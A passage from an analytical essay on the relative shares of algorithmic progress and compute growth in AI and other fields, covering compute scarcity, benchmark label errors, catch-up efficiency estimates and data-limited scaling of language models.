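If algorithms for language models improve at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, they account for 42% of progress when compute grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models, and 75% when compute doubles every two years, in line with Moore's law.

The last two columns of this table apply those two rates of compute growth to every field:

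| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Compute doubled every | Algorithmic share if compute grew 4.1× a year | Algorithmic share if compute doubled every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 8 months | 6 months | 42% | 75% |
| Image classification (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 9 months | 7 months | 40% | 73% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 13 months | 14 to 53 months, depending on the machines | 31% | 65% |
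| Image classification (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 7 months | 27% | 60% |
| Stockfish | 19 months | 32 months | 24% | 56% |

If compute had grown equally fast in every area, language models would have the highest algorithmic share and Stockfish the lowest, the reverse of their actual order. Stockfish's algorithmic share would have been 24% instead of 63% if desktop processors had improved as fast as training compute grew. Differences in compute growth are therefore enough to explain why chess has a higher share than language models.

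### Do algorithms improve faster where compute is scarce?

Language models had the fastest growth in both compute and efficiency. If scarcity drove discovery, efficiency should instead have risen fastest in fields whose compute grew slowly. Stockfish is a good test because the processors it ran on improved slowly. Its 32-fold efficiency gain in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* equals a doubling every 19 months, the slowest rate in the table.

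The figure for mixed-integer programming is probably on the high side. Hernandez and Brown took it from Bixby's tests of commercial solvers, extended to cover 21 years. They point out that Bixby ran Gurobi, a company that sells such a solver, and so had an incentive to show large gains. They also knew of no related field with faster measured progress over that period. But the tests stopped each solver after 30,000 seconds, which made the older solvers look faster than they were. Koch and colleagues estimate a slower gain, 50-fold from 2001 to 2020, which implies a doubling every 40 months. At that rate, mixed-integer programming would replace Stockfish as the case with the slowest progress.

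These rates count against the idea that scarcity speeds up discovery and fit the opposite idea somewhat better, but four fields are too few to establish either. Two rankings of four items match by chance one time in 24, and these two match only if certain estimates are used. With Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months, image classification shows slower algorithmic progress than mixed-integer programming, even though its compute grew much faster.

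The individual rates are uncertain too. Erdil and Besiroglu's interval for image classification includes the rates for all the other fields in the table. Rates can also vary widely within a single field. Ho and colleagues cite a study of reinforcement learning in which the amount of practice a program needed halved every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the target.

Following one field over time avoids some of these problems. Algorithmic progress in language models did not slow down when spending on compute took off around 2018. In linear programming, algorithms improved little between 2004 and 2011, when individual processor cores were also gaining speed more slowly than before. The scarcity explanation predicts the opposite in both cases, though many other things changed in those years.

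### Differences in research effort

Language models may have improved faster because more people worked on them. Hernandez and Brown report that private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and think this was probably important for keeping up the pace of algorithmic progress. Stockfish relies on volunteers, while the staff of leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

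Economists allow for this with a measure called the returns to research effort, which is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort when both grow steadily. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts it at about 1 for language models, on the rough assumption that both triple each year. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year, while the number of tests on its shared platform grew by 23%. Dividing the logarithms of these growth factors gives a return of about 2.1.

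By this measure, Stockfish got about twice as much progress from a given increase in effort, which gives some support to the scarcity explanation. But the result depends heavily on how researchers measure effort. Tests per day measure the computers volunteers lend, not the hours programmers spend. *Estimating Idea Production* also warns that when a field is new, narrow measures of effort can grow much faster than broad ones, and the staff of a few young companies is a narrow measure. If worldwide effort on language models only doubled each year, the return would be 1.6.

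A field can also improve quickly by putting its existing theory into practice. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), a survey of the mathematician's work, describes one release of a commercial mixed-integer solver that was almost ten times as fast as the previous version. The main addition was cutting planes, including a kind that Ralph Gomory had invented in the 1950s. Bixby's chart of solver progress labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog". Programmers had finally made those ideas work in practice, but the ideas themselves did not come from a shortage or surplus of compute in the 1990s.

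### Erdil's parity model

If algorithms and compute have contributed similar amounts in many fields, there may be a shared reason. Erdil, in *efficiency and resource use scaling parity*, points out that improvements in areas such as image classification, chess programs, and economic growth in China and India often split about evenly between using more resources and using them more efficiently.

For chess, he compares typical 1997 software on 1997 hardware, rated about 2,500, with Stockfish 8. In hippke's first experiment, Stockfish 8 was rated about 3,000 on the same hardware and 3,400 on 2015 hardware, so software accounts for 500 of the 900 points gained. hippke's later experiment lowered the 3,000 figure to about 2,850, which reduces software's contribution to 350 points, or 39%.

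Erdil's explanation assumes that people divide their budgets sensibly. Performance is the product of several factors, such as algorithmic efficiency and compute, so its growth rate is the sum of their growth rates. Each factor F grows according to an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of F = θ × F^(−β) × I^λ

I is the investment in that factor and θ is a constant. A larger β means that progress gets harder more quickly as F rises. A larger λ means that extra investment speeds up progress more at any given moment. The rest follows in four steps:

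1. A developer gets the fastest progress by dividing the budget so that the last dollar spent on each factor adds the same amount of growth. This makes λ × (growth rate of F) / I equal for all factors.
2. If every factor grows at a steady rate, investment in each must therefore stay in fixed proportion to the others, so each I grows at the same rate as the whole budget, g.
3. For F to grow steadily, the rise in I^λ must exactly offset the fall in F^(−β). This requires β × (growth rate of F) = λ × g.
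4. The growth rate of F is therefore g × λ/β. The ratio λ/β, or r, is the returns to research effort again, applied to any kind of investment.

With two factors, the algorithmic share is the return to algorithms (r) divided by the sum of the returns to algorithms and compute. The share doesn't depend on how scarce compute is, and it is one half when the two returns are equal.

Erdil sets r at 1 for compute, assuming that each dollar adds a fixed amount to the stock. An even split between compute and algorithms then requires r to be about 1 for algorithms too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the same value for language models, but for image classification Erdil cites an estimate of about 2.5. He considers this close enough to 1, but it would give algorithms a 71% share, compared with the 45% calculated from measured growth rates.

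The model's best match comes from the US economy. Erdil predicts an r of 0.3 for productivity research, based on capital's share of income, which is about 30%, and a well-known study found 0.32. But *Estimating Idea Production*, which Erdil wrote with Besiroglu and Ho, casts doubt on that study. The study's measures of research effort and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for estimating β and λ separately. The data could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on productivity.

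Erdil's main caveat is that worldwide demand for chips determines the pace of Moore's law, which a small field cannot affect. He therefore recommends comparing only the factors that a field can invest in. For language models, this brings the shares of compute and algorithms closer to even. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites a 1.3-fold yearly improvement in the computing power a dollar buys. Removing this from the 4.1-fold growth in compute leaves about 3.2-fold growth from larger budgets, and the algorithmic share rises from 42% to 48%.

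The same caveat means the model cannot explain the chess and optimization results. Stockfish's volunteers and the makers of solvers did not control how fast desktop processors improved, so they could not balance investment in chips against investment in software. Any roughly even split in those fields may be a coincidence.

The model also makes a prediction about budgets that seems wrong. If λ is the same for algorithms and compute, step 1 implies that AI companies should spend slightly less on improving algorithms than on compute for training. Yet *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Counting salaries would make the imbalance larger. Some of those experiments probably served purposes other than improving algorithms, but the gap is wide. Erdil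 calls his explanation speculative and finds none of the alternatives completely satisfactory.

### How much compute does it take to invent an algorithm?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that researchers with more compute can test more ideas, which is one reason to expect abundant compute to speed up the discovery of algorithms. If finding good algorithms required large computers, fields with little compute would be at a disadvantage.

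Barnett measured the compute used to develop 36 pre-training innovations used in two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the operations in all the experiments in the original paper. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. Researchers were therefore spending more on experiments as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

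Many important innovations still needed little compute. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight GPUs, around one three-hundredth of the compute used to train a typical notable model in 2023. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though testing some of them required a large cluster. Barnett estimates that researchers could have made about half of the innovations with only the compute used to train GPT-2, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips.

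These figures understate the compute used, since published papers leave out most failed experiments and often the later tests of whether a method still works at scale. Barnett also counts innovations without weighting them by their value. His results show that a good idea can come from a small experiment, but not how many failed experiments it took to find that idea.

Barnett thinks a real shortage of compute would lead researchers to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, and perhaps look for methods that suit small computers. The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual example, because US export controls limited its access to advanced chips. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, compare DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. That is an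 11-fold difference, although the two models differ in many ways besides their developers' supply of chips.

Most of DeepSeek's methods came from elsewhere, however, some of them from companies with plenty of compute. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, the company had developed five, and that count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Scarcity may still have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to combine efficient methods.

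### Methods developed because compute was growing

Even if an invention needs little compute, researchers may look for it only because they expect to have more compute later. Economists use the terms induced innovation and directed technical change for this tendency to direct research toward methods that use whatever is becoming cheaper or more plentiful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the idea to the transformer and other methods whose gains grow with scale.

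The argument starts from two simple formulas for an AI system's capability, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, so better algorithms help equally at every scale. An extreme alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only until A equals T. With 10 units of compute, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows. If this always held, algorithmic progress would soon stop mattering once compute stopped growing.

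But researchers may have found mostly large-scale methods because those were the ones worth looking for. While budgets were rising, a method that helped only on next year's computers was valuable, and developers could soon test it. If compute had been fixed, researchers would have had little reason to look for such methods and no way to check them. They might have found more ways to get the most out of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. This is a possible explanation, offered without evidence that research would change direction.

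If they are right, scarcity would change the kind of algorithms people invent, but not necessarily the number. This cannot be tested with the historical figures, because nobody can observe the methods that language-model researchers would have found with fixed compute.

Sanderson and colleagues looked for existing methods of both kinds, calling scale-dependent innovations compute-dependent and the rest compute-independent. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50× for the transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts designs, both compute-dependent by their classification. Their compute-independent examples, layer normalization and rotary position encoding, each give only about 1.7×. The distinction depends partly on judgement, though. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, treat mixture-of-experts as a constant 2× gain.

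Sanderson and colleagues also tested several methods in two small language models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They measured how much compute each method saved in reaching the loss of an unmodified model:

| Method | Gain in the smaller model | Gain in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing some calculations | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention, which compares each piece of text with only some of the earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |
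| Layer normalization | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of doing the same calculation | 3.48× | 1.80× |

The two compute-dependent methods made the smaller model worse and made little difference to the larger one. The table may understate the larger model's gains, however. With each method, that model ended with a lower loss than the unmodified version, so by Sanderson and colleagues' definition the gains should be at least 1.

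The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that pattern held more widely, some methods would be most useful to people with little compute, and a long shortage of compute should encourage those methods. However, two model sizes are far too few to establish a trend, and the researchers stopped training after 50,000 steps, while a full run of the larger model takes about 600,000.

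### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

The effect of scarce compute also depends on whether extra research effort can replace experiments. If it can, a field short of compute can hire more people to design each experiment more carefully. Otherwise, the shortage will slow discovery however many researchers the field has.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, using 2014–2024 data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will increase its compute per employee by σ%. Compute and researchers can replace each other fairly easily if σ is above 1, while extra researchers are useless without extra compute if σ is 0.

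The estimate of σ depended on the measure of compute. It was 2.58 using the total compute available for research, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, using the number of experiments a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models.

The two versions differ because experiments have become larger. If a company gets ten times as much compute but its best model also needs ten times as much, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, but the cost of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay.

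Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year, and no direct figures for research compute. They assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's compute that year implies a ratio of nine to one. A different ratio would not change the results if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

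Newer work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) says that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this possible bottleneck out of its model. A November 2025 newsletter post listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls for experiments because the existing data are so weak. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an ideal but expensive experiment, which would give research teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

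Compute can now also supply research effort, because AI models do part of the work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company short of compute would then have fewer automated researchers as well as fewer experiments. So far, returns to automated research seem to fall quickly. In a test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while spending on human researchers produced gains for longer.

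## How do old benchmarks and the choice of well-known problems affect the shares?

Estimates of the algorithmic share rely on past benchmark scores, so they depend partly on the benchmark's age. Researchers often find easy improvements soon after a benchmark appears, which raises the algorithmic share in its early years. Once scores approach their ceiling, the share depends heavily on the performance level an analyst chooses as the target. Only some problems have a long record of scores, and relying on them can raise or lower the estimated share.

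### Early gains and later tuning

In image classification, algorithms improved fastest at the start. In Hernandez and Brown's results, the compute that the most efficient network of each date needed to match AlexNet fell about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2014, 1.7-fold a year from 2014 to 2017, and 1.4-fold a year from 2017 to 2019. If training compute had grown steadily at its average pace from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, doubling every 7.4 months, the log share of algorithms would have fallen from 39% in the first period to 25% in the last. Some of this slowdown may be an artefact, because later designers were aiming for much higher accuracy than AlexNet's.

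SAT solving is a more extreme example. Grace reproduces solving times that João Marques-Silva collected. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994, 0.11 seconds in 1996 and 0.01 seconds in 2001. That is a 16,000-fold speedup in two years and an 11-fold speedup in the next five, although it is unclear what hardware he used.

Progress can also speed up. In the SAT competitions, solving times on repeated problems fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Grace thinks the newer computers used in 2011 explain only part of the difference.

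As a benchmark ages, researchers may also tune their programs to the test. This would inflate the algorithmic share, because it raises scores without using more compute. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked for such tuning by building a new test set of 10,000 photographs. They took these from the same website and period as the originals and gave the labellers the same instructions.

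Every network did worse on the new pictures, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The older AlexNet lost 12.5 points, while the best network of 2018 lost 10.7. If tuning had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, since their designers had the longest time to adapt to the old pictures. Each point gained on the old test came with about 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. Keeping only the easiest ones almost restored the original scores.

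Their test could not detect tuning to the quirks of the original labels, because they copied the labelling process and probably its quirks too. A network that had learned those quirks would benefit on both tests. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) kept the old pictures and replaced the labels. Several image classifiers proposed labels for each picture, five people judged the disputed ones, and a network's answer counted as correct if it matched any of the remaining labels.

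| Change of network | Points gained on original labels | Points gained on new labels |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, a leading network of 2019 | 12.3 | 7.6 |
| A ResNeXt-101 network to a larger version of it | 2.8 | 0.9 |

The early gains carried over in full, but more than a third of the later ones disappeared. Some of the later networks had learned which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use. For example, most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A program that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but two of the best networks matched it 71% of the time.

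The last row of the table matters most for the split between compute and algorithms, because the larger ResNeXt-101 differs mainly in size and still lost two thirds of its gain. Learning ImageNet's quirks therefore inflated the gains from compute as well as those from better methods, so it did not necessarily raise the algorithmic share.

### How wrong labels set a ceiling

A program that correctly names the object in a mislabelled picture loses a point, so wrong labels limit the score a program can get by answering correctly. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators rechecked all 50,000 pictures in the ImageNet set that researchers normally use for testing. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing from any ImageNet category. A third of the pictures show things from more than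 one category.

Of the 48,114 pictures with a valid category, 4,150 were originally given the wrong label. A program that never made a mistake would therefore score at most 91.4% on the original labels. EVA-02, the most accurate network Volkov and colleagues tested, scores 91.3%, which means it agrees with the original label on about 43,940 pictures. By the new labels, it is right on only about 42,570, so it must repeat the original error on at least 1,370 pictures, about a third of the mislabelled ones, unless the new labels for those pictures are wrong. It presumably learned these errors from ImageNet's training labels.

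General-purpose AI models, which depend less on ImageNet's labels, gain more accuracy when those labels are corrected. GPT-5.4's accuracy rises from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02's hardly changes. At this level of accuracy, a higher score on the original labels is poor evidence of progress from either compute or algorithms.

A target close to the benchmark's ceiling makes the algorithmic share look very high, as it did for image classification at 88% accuracy. Measuring the compute needed to reach an old, easy level avoids this problem but tends to lower the share. It also misses anything only newer methods can do. Hernandez and Brown think new capabilities are probably a larger part of progress than the efficiency gains they measured.

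When a benchmark saturates, researchers usually make a harder one, but newer benchmarks are saturating faster. Hernandez and Brown note that programs took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and seven years on ImageNet. They took nine months on GLUE, a set of language tests.

Choosing pictures that programs get wrong makes a benchmark harder, but it can also introduce more errors, because those pictures are more likely to be mislabelled. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 36–44% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, one such benchmark, are mislabelled.

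### Stitching benchmarks together

The combined scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is meant to outlast any single benchmark. Ho and colleagues assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is the same one Erdil and Besiroglu used for image classification.

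Suppose α is 1 and two models are 3 and 5 units above a benchmark's difficulty. They score 95% and 99%, a gap that is hard to tell apart from noise. On a benchmark 4 units harder, the same models score 27% and 73%, so the difference between them is clear.

Wrong answer keys still distort capability estimates, because the formula assumes that a good enough model can score 100%. If a tenth of a benchmark's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 90%, and the formula places it only 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it is. Unless harder tests correct this, the scale will understate recent progress, whether it came from compute or algorithms. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in benchmarks cap the scores.

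### The estimate of 16–60× a year

A combined scale also makes it possible to measure how quickly old capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the training compute needed to reach an existing level of capability fell by 16–60× a year between 2023 and 2025. The method has four steps:

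1. Pick a level on the Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks published by the firm Artificial Analysis.
2. Find the first model to reach that level, and look up its training compute.
3. Add each later model that reached the level with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of these models' compute against their release dates and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the yearly saving.

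The median across the levels is 16×. The 60× figure is an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most. His overall judgement is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B did better on the tests than Qwen2.5-72B, which came out seven and a half months earlier, and took about 11 times less compute to train. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 46× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering and produced about seven times as much text on the tests, so extra compute at run time offset some of the saving in training.

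The most serious objection is that there are too few data points. Each line is fitted to between two and eight models, and the results for single levels range from 2× to 30,000× a year. Epoch AI cites the 30,000× figure as a reason to distrust this approach. Ho and colleagues show how such numbers can arise. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. A line fitted through those two models would wrongly imply a 240-million-fold improvement per year, because Grok 4 used a lot of compute for its level.

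Ho and colleagues had already tried nearly the same method on their own scale. They got a median of 10× a year, with a range of 2× to 400×, and put the result in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. The MIRI estimate's author replies that Ho and colleagues' preferred method rests on only 12 models from three families. His median is also fairly stable. Removing Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which both used a great deal of compute, lowers the average from about 60× to 44× but leaves the median at 16×.

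Distillation, or training a small model on a larger one's output, is another possible source of exaggeration. Epoch AI notes that distillation does not let anyone reach a new level of capability with the same compute. MIRI deliberately includes such savings in its estimate, because developers who are catching up can learn from older models. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models to their main analysis, their estimate fell only slightly, from about 6× to 5× a year. But they could not always tell which models were distilled, since companies often keep this secret.

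Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper with Ho and colleagues, thinks the estimate of 16–60× is too high, partly because newer models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had tested for this by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies advertise with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the advertised benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning therefore seems unlikely to account for most of the estimate, although the test covered only 19 benchmarks.

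Shah still agrees that the older estimate of 3× a year is too low for catching up. He predicted that the compute needed to match the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would fall about 13-fold in a year, while the author forecast a 20-fold fall.

Savings of 16–60× would give algorithms a log share of 66–74% when compared with the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute for notable models. But the savings measure how much less compute developers need to repeat what someone has already done, while the growth in compute comes largely from attempts to do something new. Better methods may contribute much less to a model whose developers have no earlier model to copy.

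### Which problems leave a long record

Choosing well-known problems pushes the algorithmic share up, because problems often become well known when researchers make progress on them. Grace warns that her estimates are probably "optimistic rather than representative" for this reason. People write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and some of them want to show how much their field has achieved. Marques-Silva, for example, chose his SAT problems to illustrate fast progress, and his speedups are far larger than those in the competitions. Progress may also be faster on anything easy to measure, because researchers can see at once whether a change has helped, and this would raise the algorithmic share too.

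Choosing problems with long, smooth records can lower the share of progress credited to algorithms. In the comments on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a reader argued that chess is an unusual case because its long history implies slow progress. The reader called its steady ratings "more selection bias", since a field with one huge breakthrough would not have produced them, and said that for some problems a single paper had cut the compute needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

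Christiano partly agreed. He replied that work on board games began early because they gave programmers an obvious place to start. But he knew of very few problems where such a breakthrough came after people cared about the answer. He also thought that machine learning, like computer chess, advances through many small tricks.

Protein structure prediction looks like an exception to his claim, since AlphaFold 2's leap came after about 50 years of research. The comparison across fields doesn't include a log share for it. Leaving out a leap like this makes the shares look more alike, and probably lower, than they would be across all problems.

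### What a fair sample would look like

To avoid these biases, researchers would have to choose problems before knowing how much progress each would see. They could draw a random sample from a list made in a given year, such as the exercises in textbooks or the tasks at a conference, and keep every problem in it, including any that people gave up on. Sherry and Thompson's survey of textbook algorithms suggests that many of the problems would show little progress and a few would show very large gains.

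To prevent anyone from tuning a program to the tests, the tests would need new questions each time. SAT competitions already do this with randomly generated problems. Solving times for these fell by 12% a year at the easier end and 29% at the harder end, compared with 19% for the repeated practical and handcrafted problems. Grace takes this as a sign that tuning to known problems had little effect.

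Each problem would also need easy and hard versions, with several target scores fixed in advance, so that the result did not depend on one target near the maximum score. CASP comes close to a fair sample in some ways, since it uses new proteins every time and sorts them by difficulty. But entrants would also have to submit working copies of their programs, so that later researchers could run the old methods on new machines, and report all the compute they used, including for training.

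## How does the supply of data change what compute can buy?

Extra compute does less for a neural network that has run out of new examples to learn from. The scaling law for language models shows by how much:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

As before, L is the loss, E is the part of the loss that no model can avoid, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. A and α determine how quickly the loss falls as the model gets bigger, and B and β determine how quickly it falls as the amount of training text grows.

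DeepMind published values for these constants with its Chinchilla model. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from one of DeepMind's charts and found that the published values fitted them badly. Their own fit is

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

If D is fixed and the model sees each token once, more compute can only go into a bigger model. The middle term then shrinks towards zero, and the loss approaches a floor of E + B/D^β. The table uses the refitted formula to compare a developer who has only 100 billion tokens with one who can always get more text and divides compute in the best way between N and D:

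| Training compute | Loss with 100 billion tokens | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2.175 | 2.172 |
| 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.087 | 2.053 |
| 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.047 | 1.973 |
| 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.029 | 1.921 |
| No limit | 2.015 | 1.817 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the data-limited developer's loss by 0.088, and the third lowers it by only 0.018.

Only some better methods lower this floor. Making each parameter ten times as effective just moves the data-limited developer down a row, towards the same floor. But a method that learns as much from each token as the old method learned from five lowers the floor from 2.015 to 1.927. The old method could not reach a loss of 1.95 on this text with any amount of compute, so at that target the algorithmic share is 100%.

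The formula probably understates the problem for large models, because it implies that a shortage of text raises loss by the same amount at every model size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained models of five sizes on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that the increase was greater for larger models.

### Where each field gets its data

| Field | Training data | Growth in supply |
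|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Labelled photographs | None within ImageNet's 1.28 million, though some later networks used other pictures too |
| Protein structure prediction | Laboratory measurements | About 17% a year from 1994 to 2020 |
| Language models | Text written by people | About 3% a year for web text, from a very large stock |
| Go and chess programs with neural networks | Games that programs play against themselves | As fast as compute allows |
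| SAT solving and optimization | None | – |

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) gives the figure for web text and compares it with pretraining compute, which grows fourfold a year. Under Chinchilla's rule, four times as much compute requires about twice as much text, so demand quickly outgrows supply.

Forecasts of when training text will run out depend on which text counts as usable. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that developers would use up high-quality English text by 2024. A later estimate was that training sets would match all public human-written text in 2026. Some kinds of text are already scarce, including good code, mathematics, medical text and text in languages other than English (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025). Muennighoff and colleagues estimated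 that filtering one large web collection leaves around 100 million tokens of text for Basque or Slovenian.

### Training on the same text more than once

The obvious response to a shortage is to repeat the text. Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much a repeated token is worth. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that saw 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised their results in a formula for effective data:

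D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant of about 15. Four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text, and 16 passes are worth about as much as one pass over 10.5 times as much. Even endless repetition is worth no more than one pass over 16 times as much unique text.

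Repeating data also takes a great deal of compute. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results using about 7,000 times the compute that would have been optimal for a single pass.

Their formula does not account for the harm that repetition can do. A model that sees the same text too often starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text, which is called overfitting. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for this. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measures the value of repeats by comparing each run with runs of the same model on fresh text. A token was worth 87–102% of a fresh one on the second pass. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as fresh ones on average after about five passes, or after about ten if the model was small for the amount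 of training.

Chai and Xiong's results also imply that, when data is limited, adding compute can stop lowering the loss and start raising it. With 500 million unique tokens, their fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes over the data, which takes less than 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Any further compute raises the predicted loss, however the developer divides it between model size and passes.

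But they used one training recipe throughout, and better recipes move that limit. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens of web text without restricting compute. Their two main changes were to raise weight decay to as much as 30 times the usual setting and to use ensembling. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, which discourages memorising. Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

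| Recipe | Lowest loss | Text the standard recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: repeat the text and enlarge the model | 3.75 | 1× |
| Stronger weight decay, with other settings retuned | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| The same with ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two rows are extrapolations to infinitely large models, and the final row also assumes infinitely many of them. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters, matched what would otherwise take 3.75 times as much text. Their fitted curves suggest that the advantage would last as the text grows, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens, far less than leading developers use.

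Further training an existing model in mathematics gave a larger gain in data efficiency, 17.5×. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained on the full 73 billion. Part of that gain came from ordinary tuning. Using smaller batches of text at each step raised the score from training on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the run on 73 billion didn't include this change.

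Other methods add smaller gains. Xu and colleagues hid random words in a second copy of each passage and trained the model on both copies, which helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay cut the penalty for overfitting by about 70%.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) showed that these methods can make extra compute useful again. On 100 million tokens, an earlier recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOP, and more compute then made the loss worse. The paper's recipe adjusts weight decay and the learning rate as the model grows, and divides compute between bigger models, more passes over the data and more ensemble members. It reached a loss of 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

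### How self-play turns compute into data

Programs for Go and similar games can escape the shortage altogether. AlphaZero and its successors make their own training data in a loop:

1. The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. A search uses these suggestions to explore how the game might continue, and usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
2. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends.
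3. The rules of the game determine who won.
4. The network learns to predict the search's choices and the final result, and the improved network plays the next games.

In the scaling law, D now grows with compute, so the data term keeps shrinking and there is no floor of E + B/D^β.

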